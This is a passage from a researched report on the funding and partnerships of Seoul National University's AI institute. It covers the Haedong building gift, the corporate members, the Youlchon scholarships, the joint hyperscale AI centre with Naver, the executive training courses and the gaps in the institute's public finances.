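### Kim Jeong-shik's gift

In February 2019, nine months before the institute was founded, SNU accepted the largest gift in the institute's history, 50 billion won from Kim Jeong-shik for a building. ETNews converted the sum to $45.1 million. Kim, the founder of Daeduck Electronics, had long funded science and engineering education through the Haedong Science and Culture Foundation, which he set up in 1991. These gifts were usually much smaller. In April 2018, the foundation gave UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, 500 million won, a hundredth of the SNU gift (UNIST, 2018).

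Nine days after the gift, the two sides signed an agreement to set up and run the provisionally named Haedong Advanced Engineering Technology Institute. Kim died later that year. On 27 December 2021 the foundation added 3 billion won, bringing the total to 53 billion. Seoul National University College of Engineering gives no reason for the extra money, but higher construction costs are a likely explanation, since builders broke ground three months later.

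The building took longer than SNU had hoped. The university first showed the design at the AIIS anniversary symposium in December 2020, when ETNews reported that construction should finish by 2022. The completion ceremony took place on 25 April 2024. Asia Economy's *7-Story Building with Courtyard Made of 'Mokjae' Wood* describes a building of seven storeys and about 10,000 square metres, with a central courtyard framed in heavy timber. SNU held a separate inauguration on 3 December 2024, the same day as the institute's fifth anniversary symposium.

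AIIS shares what is now the Haedong Advanced Engineering Building with the AI graduate school and research clusters on general AI, embodied AI, robotics, energy, and AI that runs on portable devices, according to the engineering college. Asia Economy reported that the construction manager, HanmiGlobal, also expected start-ups to move in. It is unclear how much of the institute has moved. Its page for companies still lists its office on the second floor of another building, Research Building 942, but that address may be out of date.

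The 53 billion won gave AIIS space to work in, but the institute could not spend it on research or staff. The building belongs to the College of Engineering, while AIIS reports to the central administration.

### Corporate members

Companies began to join AIIS within ten weeks of its founding. AIIS records three memberships in its timeline:

- HyperConnect, a start-up, on 15 January 2020
- LG Science Park, a research arm of the LG group, on 16 June 2020
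- Kakao Enterprise, part of the internet group Kakao, on 6 December 2021

Naver was probably a member too. It attended the institute's retreat in July 2020, and AIIS quotes it among the members' reviews, but the timeline has no entry for its joining.

A member company can bring AIIS a problem, and the institute gathers a group of professors to discuss it for weeks or months, at first only to define the problem and plan a solution. Members also attend the two-day retreats, where they hear about new research and meet students they might hire. They can present their plans at SNU to attract recruits, and SNU researchers will visit them to give seminars on topics they choose. In return, the professors get practical problems to work on. AIIS does not publish the membership fee.

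The institute opened a Center for Industry Collaboration in January 2021 to run the scheme, led by Ham Jongmin, a former executive at Naver, Samsung and LG. Members' comments suggest that they got different things from it. HyperConnect had difficulty hiring because its service, though popular in the Middle East and Europe, was little known in Korea. It credited the retreat with helping it recruit dozens of AI engineers. Naver had a semester of discussions with specialists in language processing. LG AI Research, which was trying to modernise a whole group of companies, had only got as far as defining its problem after several sessions. AIIS chose these comments to attract more members, so they are poor evidence of how satisfied companies were overall.

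LG's 2020 agreement promised regular meetings to share results, opportunities for joint research, internships and staff exchanges, but mentioned no payment. LG was making similar arrangements elsewhere, with courses at KAIST and Sungkyunkwan University and joint research with the University of Toronto.

LG's next large project at SNU was with a different body, the AI graduate school. In April 2022 LG AI Research and the school opened a centre to study models that combine language, images and other sensory information. LG (2022) announced eight joint research topics and said it was investing more than 120 billion won over three years in its own large model, EXAONE. That money should not count as funding for AIIS.

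The timeline, which runs to February 2025, lists no new corporate member after Kakao Enterprise, though AIIS may have stopped recording them. It kept up its contacts with business, and in November 2023 held lunch talks with the shipbuilding group HD Hyundai and the holding company of the steelmaker POSCO.

### The Youlchon scholarships

On 15 June 2020, the day before LG joined, AIIS signed an agreement with the Youlchon Foundation, which belongs to the food group Nongshim. The foundation pays for AI scholarships, and the institute selects the students. The first recipients learned of their awards that August.

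The notice from Seoul National University (2021) offered three fellowships of 10 million won a semester to students in any subject who used AI in their research, and ten one-time prizes of 8 million won for work on AI methods. The prizes were open only to students in engineering, natural sciences and the convergence science graduate school. If all three fellows kept their awards for two semesters, the 2021 round would have cost the foundation 140 million won for 13 students, a small fraction of the Haedong gift.

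The scheme then expanded. AIIS announced 19 recipients in July 2022, ten more that November and 27 in August 2023. But Seoul National University's *제6회 율촌 AI장학생 수혜자를 찾습니다* (2024) offered just one new fellowship, and a second type of prize now rewarded students who had already done good applied research. The fellowship still paid 10 million won a semester for up to five years, or up to 100 million won in total, subject to a review every semester.

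The money from Nongshim's foundation supports students rather than the institute's own work. AIIS chooses the recipients, which gives it some influence, since it can encourage applied AI in departments that have little money for it. The institute also helps the foundation find good candidates.

### The Naver centre

Naver's agreement with SNU was the institute's most ambitious partnership. The two signed it on 10 May 2021 to create a joint centre for "hyperscale" AI, meaning very large models. AIIS's *Projects* states the goal as a "GPT-3 level system" in Korean within three years, referring to the language model that the American company OpenAI had released in 2020. ActuIA's *NAVER and Seoul National University Collaborate to Create NLP Model* reported a more ambitious goal of surpassing GPT-3.

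The newspaper article *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Massive AI Joint Research* puts the investment at several tens of billions of won over three years for research and infrastructure. The English version's headline gives the figure as hundreds of billions, which is probably a translation error. Korean counts large sums in units of 100 million, and several hundred of those units make tens of billions.

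Naver was to share its supercomputer and its data. Kang reported that about 100 researchers from the two sides would take part, although AIIS counts about 100 engineers of its own. Naver's researchers would help supervise SNU's graduate students, and SNU would send students to Naver as interns. It is not known how much of the investment was cash for SNU and how much was the value of Naver's computers and staff, so the total can't be treated as income for AIIS.

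By one measure, Naver reached the goal in May, the same month it signed. It unveiled HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model with 204 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Asia Economy's *Naver and Kakao Launch Full-Scale Competition in Mega AI Technology* calls HyperCLOVA "independently developed", and the dates support this. Naver had bought its supercomputer the previous October, and a model of that size takes far longer to build than the three weeks between the signing and the unveiling.

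Besides its size, which did not guarantee better performance, HyperCLOVA had the advantage of more Korean training data. Naver reported that 97 per cent of the model's training data was in Korean and that it had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean text as GPT-3. That September, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring* (Kim et al., 2021) described a version with 82 billion parameters and three successful uses of it inside the company. Korea therefore got a model of about GPT-3's scale well within three years, but the joint centre deserves little credit for the original version.

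Naver opened a research space inside AIIS on 1 December 2021, seven months into the centre's work. By then the partners had presented some of their papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and two Naver researchers had become adjunct professors at SNU. Kang reports in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Large-Scale AI Research* that more than 50 students had worked on joint projects and ten of them had interned at Naver.

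The centre's three years ended in May 2024, and there seems to be no later public account of what it achieved. The partners had also wanted to build an AI that could understand language, images and voice together, and it is unclear how far they got. Naver produced a successor model, HyperCLOVA X, but on Futurium, a European Commission website, it attributes the model to years of research and development by its own cloud division. SNU researchers may have contributed ideas or later joined the company. AIIS was also one of several partners, as Naver reported that it had set up a centre of similar size at KAIST.

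### The executive course and other training

AIIS began its course for chief executives on 17 March 2022. The first class finished in three months, but the second ran from March to October 2023. The fifth had finished by the end of October 2026, and the sixth will start in March 2027. The course is also open to other company executives, senior officials from public bodies and members of the professions. SNU professors and people who run AI companies teach it.

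Those who finish the course receive a certificate in the name of SNU's president and can join the university's alumni association, 방 reported. Access to the alumni may matter as much as the teaching, because they are a valuable network in Korean business and government. The institute also gets to know people who could commission research or become members. Executive courses normally charge tuition, so this one is probably a regular source of income for AIIS, but 방 does not mention the fee or the class size.

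The institute also began to train staff for particular organisations. It started a course with Woori Bank in April 2022, one with the CJ group in June 2023 and one on AI and financial technology with the bank IBK that October. A data science course with the Korea Institute of Finance ended in July 2024. AIIS and the Mogam Institute of Biomedical Research trained researchers to use AI in biology. These courses multiplied after the last recorded corporate membership, so companies may have come to work with the institute more often through training than through membership.

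### What is missing from the accounts

No annual budget for AIIS is public, so it is impossible to say whether its income grew between 2019 and 2026, or how much of it came from SNU, companies or the state.

Some of what AIIS funds is known, but not the amounts. Each year it funds about ten forums, in which more than five professors who are new to AI meet to study it, and about ten research groups that are ready for a harder project. These look like small starter grants, since AIIS describes them as support for study meetings and for running a group. Professors would need other funding for a large project.

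A government grant to an affiliated professor is not necessarily a grant to the institute. Kim Hyun-seop's education ministry funding, for example, predates AIIS. In September 2023 the institute held a technical meeting for a "Core AI Technology Development Project", which may have had government funding, but the institute's timeline doesn't list a funder or an amount.

Private gifts to SNU for AI can also bypass the institute. In October 2025, Kim Jaecheol, honorary chairman of Dongwon Group, pledged SNU 2.5 billion won a year for ten years. Asia Economy's *Kim Jaecheol, Honorary Chairman of Dongwon Group, Donates 25 Billion Won*, which does not mention AIIS, reports that the money will pay for scholarships and special teaching for 30 undergraduates a year.

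By 2026 SNU also had a shortage of electricity that donations could not quickly fix. Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] 고가 GPU 서버 구입하고도 가동 못하는 서울대…4년 뒤에나 전력 증설* (2026) reported in October that the engineering college could not run a GPU server worth 95.7 million won because of the shortage. The natural sciences college had to delay research and move equipment, and SNU did not expect more power until about 2030. It is unknown whether any of the institute's own machines stood idle. But many of its professors work in those two colleges and depend on the colleges' computers, so the shortage probably slowed some of their research.
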